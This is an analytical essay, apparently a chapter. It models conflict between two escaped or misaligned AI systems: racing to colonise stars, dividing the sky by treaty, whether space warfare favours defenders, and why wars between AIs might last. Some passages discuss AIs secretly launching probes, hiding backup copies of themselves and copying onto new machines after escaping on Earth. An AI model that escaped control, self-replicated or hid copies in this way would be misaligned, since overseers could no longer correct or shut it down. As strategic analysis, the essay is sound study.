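Even if A and B set aside every quarrel they inherited and promised never to attack each other, they could still waste much of what they both want by racing to claim valuable resources that nobody owns yet. There may be few of these left on Earth, but most of the matter and energy that an open-ended goal could use is around other stars.

Two AI systems, A and B, might race to claim a star that is worth 100 units to each of them. They send probes, robotic spacecraft that can build whatever they need from local material, and each side's chance of claiming the star equals its share of all the probes. If either side spends 25 units on probes, the other does best by spending 25 too. Each then has an even chance of winning the star, so its expected gain is 50 − 25 = 25 units. If they tossed a coin for the star instead, each would expect to gain 50. The race uses up half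 the star's value even though neither side attacks the other, and with ten equal rivals it would use up 90 per cent.

This assumes that extra spending always improves the chance of winning. Whether it does in space depends on physics and on how long the race lasts.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, set out to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, but his model covers any colonists who can't enforce property rights in empty space. It works as follows:

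1. A probe lands at a star and grows into a colony, which launches more probes. An empty star belongs to whoever arrives first.
2. Colonists behave differently, perhaps because they have different goals. Some launch many slow probes, while others launch fewer fast ones or leave sooner.
3. The faster colonists claim the next stars, so the next generation of probes at the frontier comes from them.
4. After many generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are those that advance as fast as they can without dying out.

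Let x be the distance between one colony and the next, and T the time from one landing to the next. Each colony launches N probes, and one in M survives. The frontier then moves at the highest x/T for which N/M is at least 1.

If N/M were above 1, some colonists could get ahead of the others by leaving earlier with fewer probes, or by flying further and losing more of them, and still keep up their numbers. Competition therefore pushes N/M down to 1, so that on average only one probe from each colony survives. Each colony then founds only one other, even if it could have founded a hundred by travelling more slowly.

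Hanson gives an example of how much colonists might spend on this. Suppose that probes face a constant risk per light-year and only one in a trillion survives the trip. Halving the risk per light-year would let one in a million survive, so it is worth spending up to a million times as much on each probe. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences spend what they have on catching up instead of settling down.

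Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. He doesn't estimate how much would be lost, and the share could be tiny. Crossing our galaxy at nearly the speed of light takes about 100,000 years, while a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. Colonists who captured all of such a star's light during the race would use about a hundred-thousandth of what it gives off in its lifetime. They might waste far more if they could quickly turn the star's mass into energy.

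The model's result also depends on fast travel. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) simulates civilisations spreading through a galaxy like ours. Strategies that exhausted their surroundings won in the end only if colonisation was fast enough. Otherwise, more sustainable strategies did better. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later and less technical account of his model, Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

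### How much speed is worth

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what speed would cost a civilisation that could turn matter entirely into energy. It has a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and uses the rest to power them. The available energy is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. Bringing the probes to speed v takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore:

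v = c√(1 − f²)

The table applies this to 1,000 tonnes of matter and probes of one tonne each.

| Fraction made into probes | Probes | Speed | Time to travel 200 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.866c | 231 years |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.995c | 201 years |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99995c | 200 years |

Cutting the number of probes to a fifth saves 30 years. Cutting it to a tenth of that saves only one more.

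Probes also need fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe travelling at 0.866c needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload, and one travelling at 0.995c needs almost 20 times. The faster fleet delivers only about a twenty-seventh as much payload. Dust also limits speed, because hitting a grain will destroy a fast enough probe.

If both sides can see everything, the side with more resources wins. Suppose B uses 100 tonnes of matter to build and launch 50 probes at 0.866c. If A has 150 tonnes, it can send 50 probes to the same stars at 0.943c and reach those 200 light-years away 19 years before B. Even with 101 tonnes, A would arrive about nine months before B. B could instead send ten probes at 0.995c and win ten stars, but if A saw this, it could change its plan and win those too.

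B's best hope is therefore secrecy. If A doesn't know which stars B has chosen, it can't outrun every probe B might have sent. Sandberg expects such a race to reward stealth, random choices of target and early launches. Once both sides' probes travel as fast as dust allows, each side can still send more of them, which he compares to lottery tickets. Racing could waste the most at this stage, as it did in the example of the star worth 100 units.

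Launching early has a drawback, since a faster probe that leaves later may overtake. Waiting for d years pays if:

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

Here L is the distance in light-years, v₁ is the speed available now, and v₂ is the speed available after the wait, both as fractions of the speed of light. Over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology stops improving. That would give A and B time to negotiate. But if B is poorer and expects to lose an open race, it has a reason to launch secretly during the wait, or to attack A's launchers before they are ready.

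### Claiming nearby resources first

A poorer side can also win by taking a detour. In one of Sandberg's examples, one group controls 80 per cent of the Solar System's resources and sends probes at 0.83c to a destination 200 light-years away, where they arrive after about 240 years. A second group can manage only 0.55c and would take 361 years to fly there directly. But if it settles nearby stars first and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it can get there in as little as 214 years. It wins only if it gathers resources for at least seven years and no more than 40.

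The richer group loses only because it made a mistake. It could also have used its faster probes to take the nearby stars first. So a race for distant stars may be decided near home, where each side is trying to build up its industry.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* concerns Dyson swarms, huge numbers of solar collectors around a star. One commenter agrees that starting a year late would be decisive, but argues that this is why no side with the technology would wait that long. If self-copying factories doubled every month, a year's head start would make one side 4,096 times as large as the other. Two sides that started together might stay level, but either would fall behind if it alone paused for talks.

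### Limits on the waste

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonists, and there may not be many. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, propose sending huge numbers of probes directly to other galaxies. Each would then send probes to the stars in its galaxy, so two generations could settle everything within reach. If greedy and restrained colonists started in equal numbers, and the greedy ones founded 10 per cent more colonies in each generation, they would be only 21 per cent more numerous after two generations, but would outnumber the restrained ones by almost 14,000 to one after a hundred.

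The colonists' goals also needn't drift. Animals mutate when they reproduce, but a probe can carry several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct errors. Suppose B's only goal is to expand and A's goal is to prove theorems. A can send equally fast probes, with instructions to start proving theorems once no empty stars remain within reach. The extra instructions would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about nine hours late after a billion light-years, much less than the delay a few collisions with dust could cause.

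The accelerating expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end, and a patient AI can wait until then to pursue its goal. This gives good reason to doubt that only goals like B's would survive. The race could still be wasteful, because A preserves its goal by racing as hard as B does. Even if every copy were perfect, selection could also act on differences that existed before launch.

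Sandberg reaches the more encouraging conclusion that settling space need not waste significant resources. He calculates that the matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96c towards each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. But he warns that rivals could cause major waste if they lost contact before agreeing on good rules. He cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because computing might be far more efficient when the universe is colder. If that is even roughly right, the greatest loss might come from burning fuel now to stop a rival from getting it, rather than from launching probes.

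### A treaty to divide the sky

A and B could avoid the race by dividing the sky before either launches. For example, A might take every star in 60% of the sky and B the stars in the other 40%. Neither would then have to outrun the other, so each could travel at whatever speed left it with the most resources to use.

Nobody can reliably recall a probe sent to break the treaty. Suppose B sends one into A's part of the sky at 0.995c and A finds out a year later. A radio signal would take about 200 years to catch up, and the probe could ignore it. Hanson thinks enforcement is possible while the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, because a richer and more advanced force can set out later and overrun the side that cheated. Once progress slows, enforcement becomes much harder. The best time for a treaty is therefore before the technology matures, although B may be tempted to launch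 in secret during the same period.

Such a launch could be hard to detect. Sandberg mentions one proposed payload of only 30 grams. Sending it at 0.866c, with enough fuel to stop, would take about as much energy as a large hydrogen bomb releases. An AI that collected most of the Sun's light could easily hide that use of energy.

A and B might do better to agree before launch to give every probe the same jointly designed goals, an arrangement called a value handshake. No probe would then have a reason to cheat, so nobody would have to enforce the treaty from a distance. However, A and B would have to control every launcher, since a single secret probe could carry different orders and copy itself.

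Escrow would work badly over these distances. A would learn of a violation 1,000 light-years away at least 1,000 years after it happened, and any collateral B left in the home system would probably be worth less to B than billions of stolen stars.

A could instead protect its share by occupying it quickly, so that a cheater who left later would find few empty stars. But then A would have to travel nearly as fast as in a race. A treaty that neither side can verify would still save something, but much less than a verifiable one.

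### Whether owners could keep their claims

A treaty is worth less if either side can later take the other's stars by force. Sandberg assumes this never happens, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could burn everything it owned rather than let an invader have it. The invader would then have used its own resources for nothing, unless it had goals other than gaining resources.

B's threat to burn a star system if A invades has to be convincing. Suppose the system is worth 100 units to A and invading it uses up 10. A will invade unless it thinks B is at least 90 per cent likely to burn the system. As with other threats to retaliate after a defeat, B might not want to carry this one out, and an automatic trigger could go off by mistake.

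Conquest might not be worthwhile even without such a threat. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that expansion takes enormously more resources when colonists have to conquer occupied sites. Hanson likewise assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, though he allows that attackers might have the means to destroy a colony from far away. An AI that wanted the colony's resources would gain nothing from destroying them, but a spiteful one might still do so.

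Strong defences also protect cheats. If B's secret probe settles in A's part of the sky and A can't remove it, B keeps what it took. Making claims easier to defend therefore leaves less reason for war later, but more to gain by arriving first.

### War between galaxies

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, gives the most detailed argument that defenders would win. He imagines two equally advanced civilisations, each using the energy of an entire galaxy. One is in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. The attacker has three main weapons:

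- Lasers give no warning, because the beam travels as fast as the news of it. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. A target that moves at random will be somewhere else.
- Missiles travelling near the speed of light can steer towards moving targets. But one launched at 0.9c gives the defender up to about 280,000 years of warning, and the defender only has to push it slightly off course.
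- Invasion ships have to slow down, which makes them easy to see, and then fight an enemy whose factories are all nearby.

A careful defender would live in billions of scattered habitats that changed course at random, with hidden backups and enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Spreading out would make its computers slower to exchange information. Millidge still concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could gain, so even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by not attacking.

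He allows for exceptions. An attacker might hate the defender enough to attack regardless of the resources it would use up. A young or unprepared civilisation might also keep most of its industry around stars, whose positions an enemy can predict millions of years ahead. A surprise attack could destroy that industry with far fewer resources, which might tempt a rival to start a preventive war before the civilisation dispersed.

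### Checking the optics

Millidge's account of lasers contains a mistake. He suggests that an aperture (the opening or array that the light leaves from) thousands of kilometres wide could focus a beam on a target a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. But all beams spread, and the width of the spot is roughly:

spot width = λL/D

Here λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture. Andromeda is about 2.4 × 10²² metres away. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a 300-kilometre spot needs an aperture about 8 × 10¹⁰ metres wide, or half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An aperture of 5,000 kilometres would give a spot almost 5 million kilometres wide. Millidge's figure for telescopes is much closer to the required width. He says that seeing details one kilometre across in Andromeda would take an array 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance, which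 implies an aperture about a third as wide as the Earth–Sun distance for a 300-kilometre spot.

The correction helps the defender only slightly. With the smaller aperture, less than a hundred-thousandth of the beam's power would hit a planet the size of the Earth. But Millidge assumes that a whole galaxy's lasers fire together with a power of 10³⁵ watts, and even that fraction would blow the planet apart in a few minutes. The attacker could also build the larger aperture. A solid disc with a diameter of half the Earth–Sun distance has less than 2 per cent of the area of a shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, and Millidge's civilisations already surround their stars with structures of that kind.

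An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out the same mistake and concludes that defence has an even greater advantage than Millidge thinks. But it overcorrects by putting the necessary aperture at 100–1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance, when its own formula gives about 0.6 times that distance for a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres.

Some of the critique's other objections favour the attacker. Millidge suggests hiding behind black holes, but a black hole's gravity bends light around it and can concentrate the beam on whatever is behind. Scattered habitats also give off as much heat as crowded ones, so spreading out doesn't make a civilisation invisible. Deflecting a missile takes considerable energy too. The critique estimates that moving a million-tonne missile 100 kilometres off course, starting one light-hour away, would take about 10²⁰ joules. But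 launching that missile at 0.9c would take at least a million times as much energy, so the defender's advantage remains largely intact.

Other civilisations might also discourage an attack. Nautilus' *What military theory tells us about future space warfare* reports Janne Korhonen's argument that neighbours might see the aggression and join the fight. This wouldn't help B if A were its only neighbour. Another Nautilus article uses evolutionary biology and theories of international relations to argue that colonising space could make human extinction more likely.

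Millidge says that attack and defence are more evenly matched over shorter distances. At ten light-years, a laser needs an aperture only about 315 kilometres wide to make a 300-kilometre spot, and the information used to aim it is 20 years old when the beam arrives, rather than 5 million. If A and B both escaped on Earth, they would begin much closer than that, and neither would yet have spread its machines to other stars. His argument for peace would apply to their descendants in separate galaxies, but A and B would first have to get through the period when he thinks war is most likely.

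## Why a conflict might last

If A and B went to war while they were still close together, the war might end in minutes or last for centuries. One objection to the idea of an endless war is that neither side would start one, because both would foresee it and almost any settlement is better than fighting forever.

An agent that wouldn't start a war it knew would be endless might still accept a small risk of one. Suppose peace is worth 5 units to agent A, a short war is worth 6, and an endless war is worth nothing. If A thinks a war has a 10 per cent chance of being endless, fighting has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than peace is worth, so A attacks. A war can also continue for a different reason than the one that started it, so A might be unable to stop even after its original reason for fighting has disappeared.

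### What fighting reveals

Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, points out that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop while both could still fight. So the fighting must usually change something in a way that makes a deal possible. If the war began because of private information, fighting can do this by changing what each side believes.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A would win 40 per cent of its battles against a strong B and 70 per cent against a weak one. A defeat is twice as likely if B is strong, so each defeat doubles the odds that B is strong.

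| Battles A has lost in a row | Chance that B is strong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 89% |

A weak B can claim to be strong, but it can't easily fake a series of victories. As A becomes convinced that B is strong, it lowers its demand until B accepts. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, argues that war stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it. In his model, they also learn from the offers they make and refuse. Neither has to expect defeat, because they can settle as soon as they roughly agree on the odds. In 2006, Slantchev published a correction to his proof that the fighting can last just long enough to reveal how strong one side is, but he had already noted that the broader principle also follows from other models.

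Learning can still take a long time. Even if B is strong, A has a 6 per cent chance of winning the first three battles, and those wins would leave A 84 per cent sure that B was weak. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, ask why enemies who can exchange offers at any time don't settle as quickly as buyers and sellers do in standard models. They find that wars over hidden military strength can last a long time. The chance of a settlement falls after the start of the war and rises again later.

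*Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell, 2004) compares uncertainty about the balance of power with uncertainty about how much each side minds losses from fighting. If A loses a battle, it learns something about B's strength, but little about how much B minds its own losses. A can learn that only by seeing which offers B refuses.

It is even harder to learn whether a rival wants everything. *Slow to Learn* (2018) finds that fighting may not fully reveal this, so the usual argument that beliefs converge through fighting does not hold. One of its examples is the American attempt, after the attacks of September 11, to reach a settlement that would have left the Taliban in power. Talking couldn't remove the Taliban's uncertainty about American aims. B would have the same difficulty with A, because an AI that wanted everything might begin by asking for only 60 per cent.

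AI systems could also change faster than their rivals can learn about them. If B rewrites its software every week, its rivals can predict little about the next battle from one B lost last month.

### When learning prolongs a war

In a preventive war, system A fights because system B will soon be stronger, so learning exactly how strong B is now doesn't help end the war. A has a reason to stop only once it has destroyed whatever was making B stronger, or once B has overtaken it.

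Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba's *Information, Commitment, and War* (2011) studies wars that involve both hidden information and shifting power. Suppose A and B go to war because they disagree about who would win. After a month they agree on the odds and are ready to settle. A then captures one of B's laboratories and finds plans for a successor that would cut A's chance of winning from 70 to 30 per cent. In the power-station example, B couldn't credibly promise enough to make up for a shift that large. A therefore fights on, and now wants to destroy B's laboratories as well as win a larger share. Wolford and colleagues find that war aims can grow in this way, and that a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

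Powell describes Britain's path to the Second World War in similar terms. Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war once it was confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

A preventive attack can also convince its victim that no peace is safe, as *Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) describes. State A attacks state B and says that B was planning to attack first. B knows it had no such plan, so it treats A's explanation as an excuse and concludes that A is aggressive by nature. States in B's position have demanded unconditional surrender and the replacement of the enemy's government. An AI in B's position might demand to rewrite its rival's goals, which the rival could consider as bad as being destroyed.

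Even these wars can end without total victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, argue that destruction reduces what either side can gain by fighting on, which can eventually make peace possible. But by then the war may have destroyed much of what the two sides were fighting over.

### Evidence from human wars

Weisiger tested these ideas on 103 wars between states. He measured how much the balance of military capabilities had shifted before each war, as a sign that one side might fear decline. The table gives his statistical model's predictions for wars that followed small and large shifts, with other factors held at typical values.

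| | Small shift before the war | Large shift before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under two months | About half a year |
| Wars lasting over a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars ending in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

More intense fighting led to faster settlements only when the earlier shift in power was small. This fits the theory, because battles can resolve a disagreement about how strong each side is now, but they can't remove a side's fear about the future.

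Weisiger calls prewar shifts an imperfect measure of the fear of decline. The link between shifts and more destructive wars is also statistically significant only when the analysis controls for other factors, such as terrain. Still, the causes of long wars matter. Half of the wars between states ended within about four months, but the tenth that were both long and intense caused 86 per cent of all battle deaths.

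Civil wars last much longer than wars between states. Powell cites data that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, compared with only six of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. He also quotes Fearon, who observes that after a few years, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. Something other than private information must then be keeping the war going.

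All this evidence comes from wars between humans. Armies take weeks to move and years to rebuild, while two AI systems might fight a whole campaign in an hour. The finding that fear of decline makes wars longer may therefore apply to AI better than the figures for how long those wars lasted.

### What could keep AI systems fighting

An AI might irreversibly commit itself to punishing a rival that refuses its demand. For example, AI A could make its threat to AI B convincing by giving up the ability to stop its own weapons. If B refused and war began, the war would continue even if, a year later, both fully agreed about who was winning and wished they had settled.

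If B has backups, A may never be able to confirm that it has eliminated B. Suppose A has captured every machine B was known to use, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a working copy survives. Each search of the world's computers has a 90 per cent chance of finding a copy if one exists. If the first search finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls to about 9 per cent. If a second search also finds nothing, it falls to about 1 per cent.

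Now suppose that 10 of the original 50 percentage points represent places that A can't search. However many searches A makes, the chance that a copy of B survives never falls below about 17 per cent. B can't easily end the war by surrendering either, because it could hand over a list of its backups but couldn't prove that the list was complete.

System A doesn't need to find every copy of its rival to be reasonably safe. If it controlled all the large data centres, it could stop searching and guard them, though it might have to do so forever.

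B may also be able to replace its losses indefinitely by copying itself onto new machines. Suppose A destroys a tenth of B's machines every day and B builds 100 new ones. B will settle at 1,000 machines, where its daily losses equal its daily production. The war could go on for years without bringing A closer to victory. To win, A would have to destroy B's factories or cut off their supplies.

### What could help them stop

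Other features of AI systems would tend to shorten wars. A and B could exchange thousands of offers in the time diplomats need to arrange a meeting. They could pause after every battle, update their forecasts and negotiate again. Fearon and Jin's result suggests that frequent offers might not be enough when the secret is military strength, but even a war of many battles could end quickly if each battle takes only seconds.

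An AI could also keep exact records of its own losses. Human governments often learn about defeats late, from officers who have reasons to hide them. A would know immediately how many machines it had lost and could stop as soon as fighting was no longer worthwhile. However, it would have to estimate B's losses, and B could forge its own records.

A human leader may keep fighting because admitting failure would mean losing power. Weisiger expects such wars to be limited, since citizens eventually learn how badly the war is going. An AI with a single set of goals might not have this problem, because it could rewrite a policy it realised was a mistake. But this ability also makes its offers of peace less reliable. If A can become peaceful in a second, it can become hostile again just as quickly, unless it binds itself in a way that B can check.

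Misaligned AI systems might keep fighting even if they have perfect information. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) shows that costly fighting can occur between states that know everything relevant about each other.

### The cost of armed peace

A ceasefire doesn't end the waste if both sides have to stay ready to fight. *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) compares military spending with estimates of the damage from wars, and concludes that arming has reduced human welfare more than war has. Most states pay for weapons most of the time, while wars are relatively rare.

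Suppose A and B are equally strong and share a resource that yields 1 unit per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10 units today. Each side receives 0.5 units per period and spends 0.1 of that on weapons. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole resource, and the winner no longer needs weapons. The war causes a one-time loss of 1.5 units, which they share equally.

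| Outcome | Calculation | Value to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Armed peace | (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 | 4.0 |
| Decisive war | (10 − 1.5)/2 | 4.25 |
| Disarmed peace | 0.5 × 10 | 5.0 |

As in the earlier example of guarding a 60–40 split, both sides prefer a disarmed peace to war, and war to an armed peace. But a disarmed peace requires each to trust the other's promise not to rearm. Without that trust, A and B may fight even though neither is growing stronger than the other and neither has any secrets.

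An arms race can turn a stable rivalry into a war. Suppose each side at first spends only 0.05 units per period on weapons, so armed peace is worth 4.5 units to each. Each then adds new defences to match the other's new weapons. The balance of power never changes, but once both are spending more than 0.075 units per period, each expects to do better by going to war.

Patient agents are more likely to prefer war to armed peace, because they care more about future spending on weapons. If the discount factor were 0.8, armed peace would be worth 2.0 to each side and war only 1.75, so A and B would keep the peace.

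A and B would also prefer war only if they thought it would probably be decisive. If the winner had to keep spending 0.1 units per period to guard against the loser's hidden copies, war would be worth only 3.75 to each side. They would therefore prefer war only if they thought the chance of this was less than 50 per cent. Hidden backups can thus discourage anyone from starting a war, even though they can also make one harder to finish.

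Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, uses this kind of model to argue that the Iraq War, which began in 2003, arose from the costs of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq. The decision in such a case depends on what the two sides expect a war to cost. They can be badly wrong about that, and the fighting in Iraq lasted for years.

Coe also concludes that preventing such a war can leave both sides worse off. If outsiders raised the joint cost of war in the example from 1.5 to 2.5 units, war would be worth only 3.75 to each side, so A and B would stay at peace. But each would get 4.0 instead of the 4.25 it had expected from fighting. Outsiders might still be right to prevent the war, especially if they would be among its victims. To make A and B better off as well, outsiders would have to help them disarm.

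### Short wars, long wars and permanent division

The theory suggests different outcomes for different causes of conflict.

| Cause | Likely outcome | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information about strength | Short war | Battles and refused offers reveal the odds |
| Fear of a rival's growth | Long war | One side can no longer threaten the other, or the shift in power is complete |
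| Belief that a rival will always want more | Long war | One side surrenders completely, or proves that its aims are limited |
| Irreversible, incompatible demands | Long war | One side loses the means to carry out its threat |
| Affordable defences, but no binding promises | Permanent armed division | Both sides find a way to verify disarmament |

The effect of first-strike advantages on a conflict's length is harder to predict. If the first strike succeeds, the war may be over almost immediately. If it fails, the attacker can no longer surprise its victim and may be ready to settle, but the victim will have little reason to trust it.

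One war could also pass through several of these stages. A and B might start fighting because they disagree about who is stronger, then keep fighting because A discovers how fast B is growing. If A destroys B's laboratories but can't find all of B's backups, both might stop attacking and spend heavily on defence. If they later spread to separate galaxies, where defenders probably have the advantage, they could remain armed against each other for as long as they exist.
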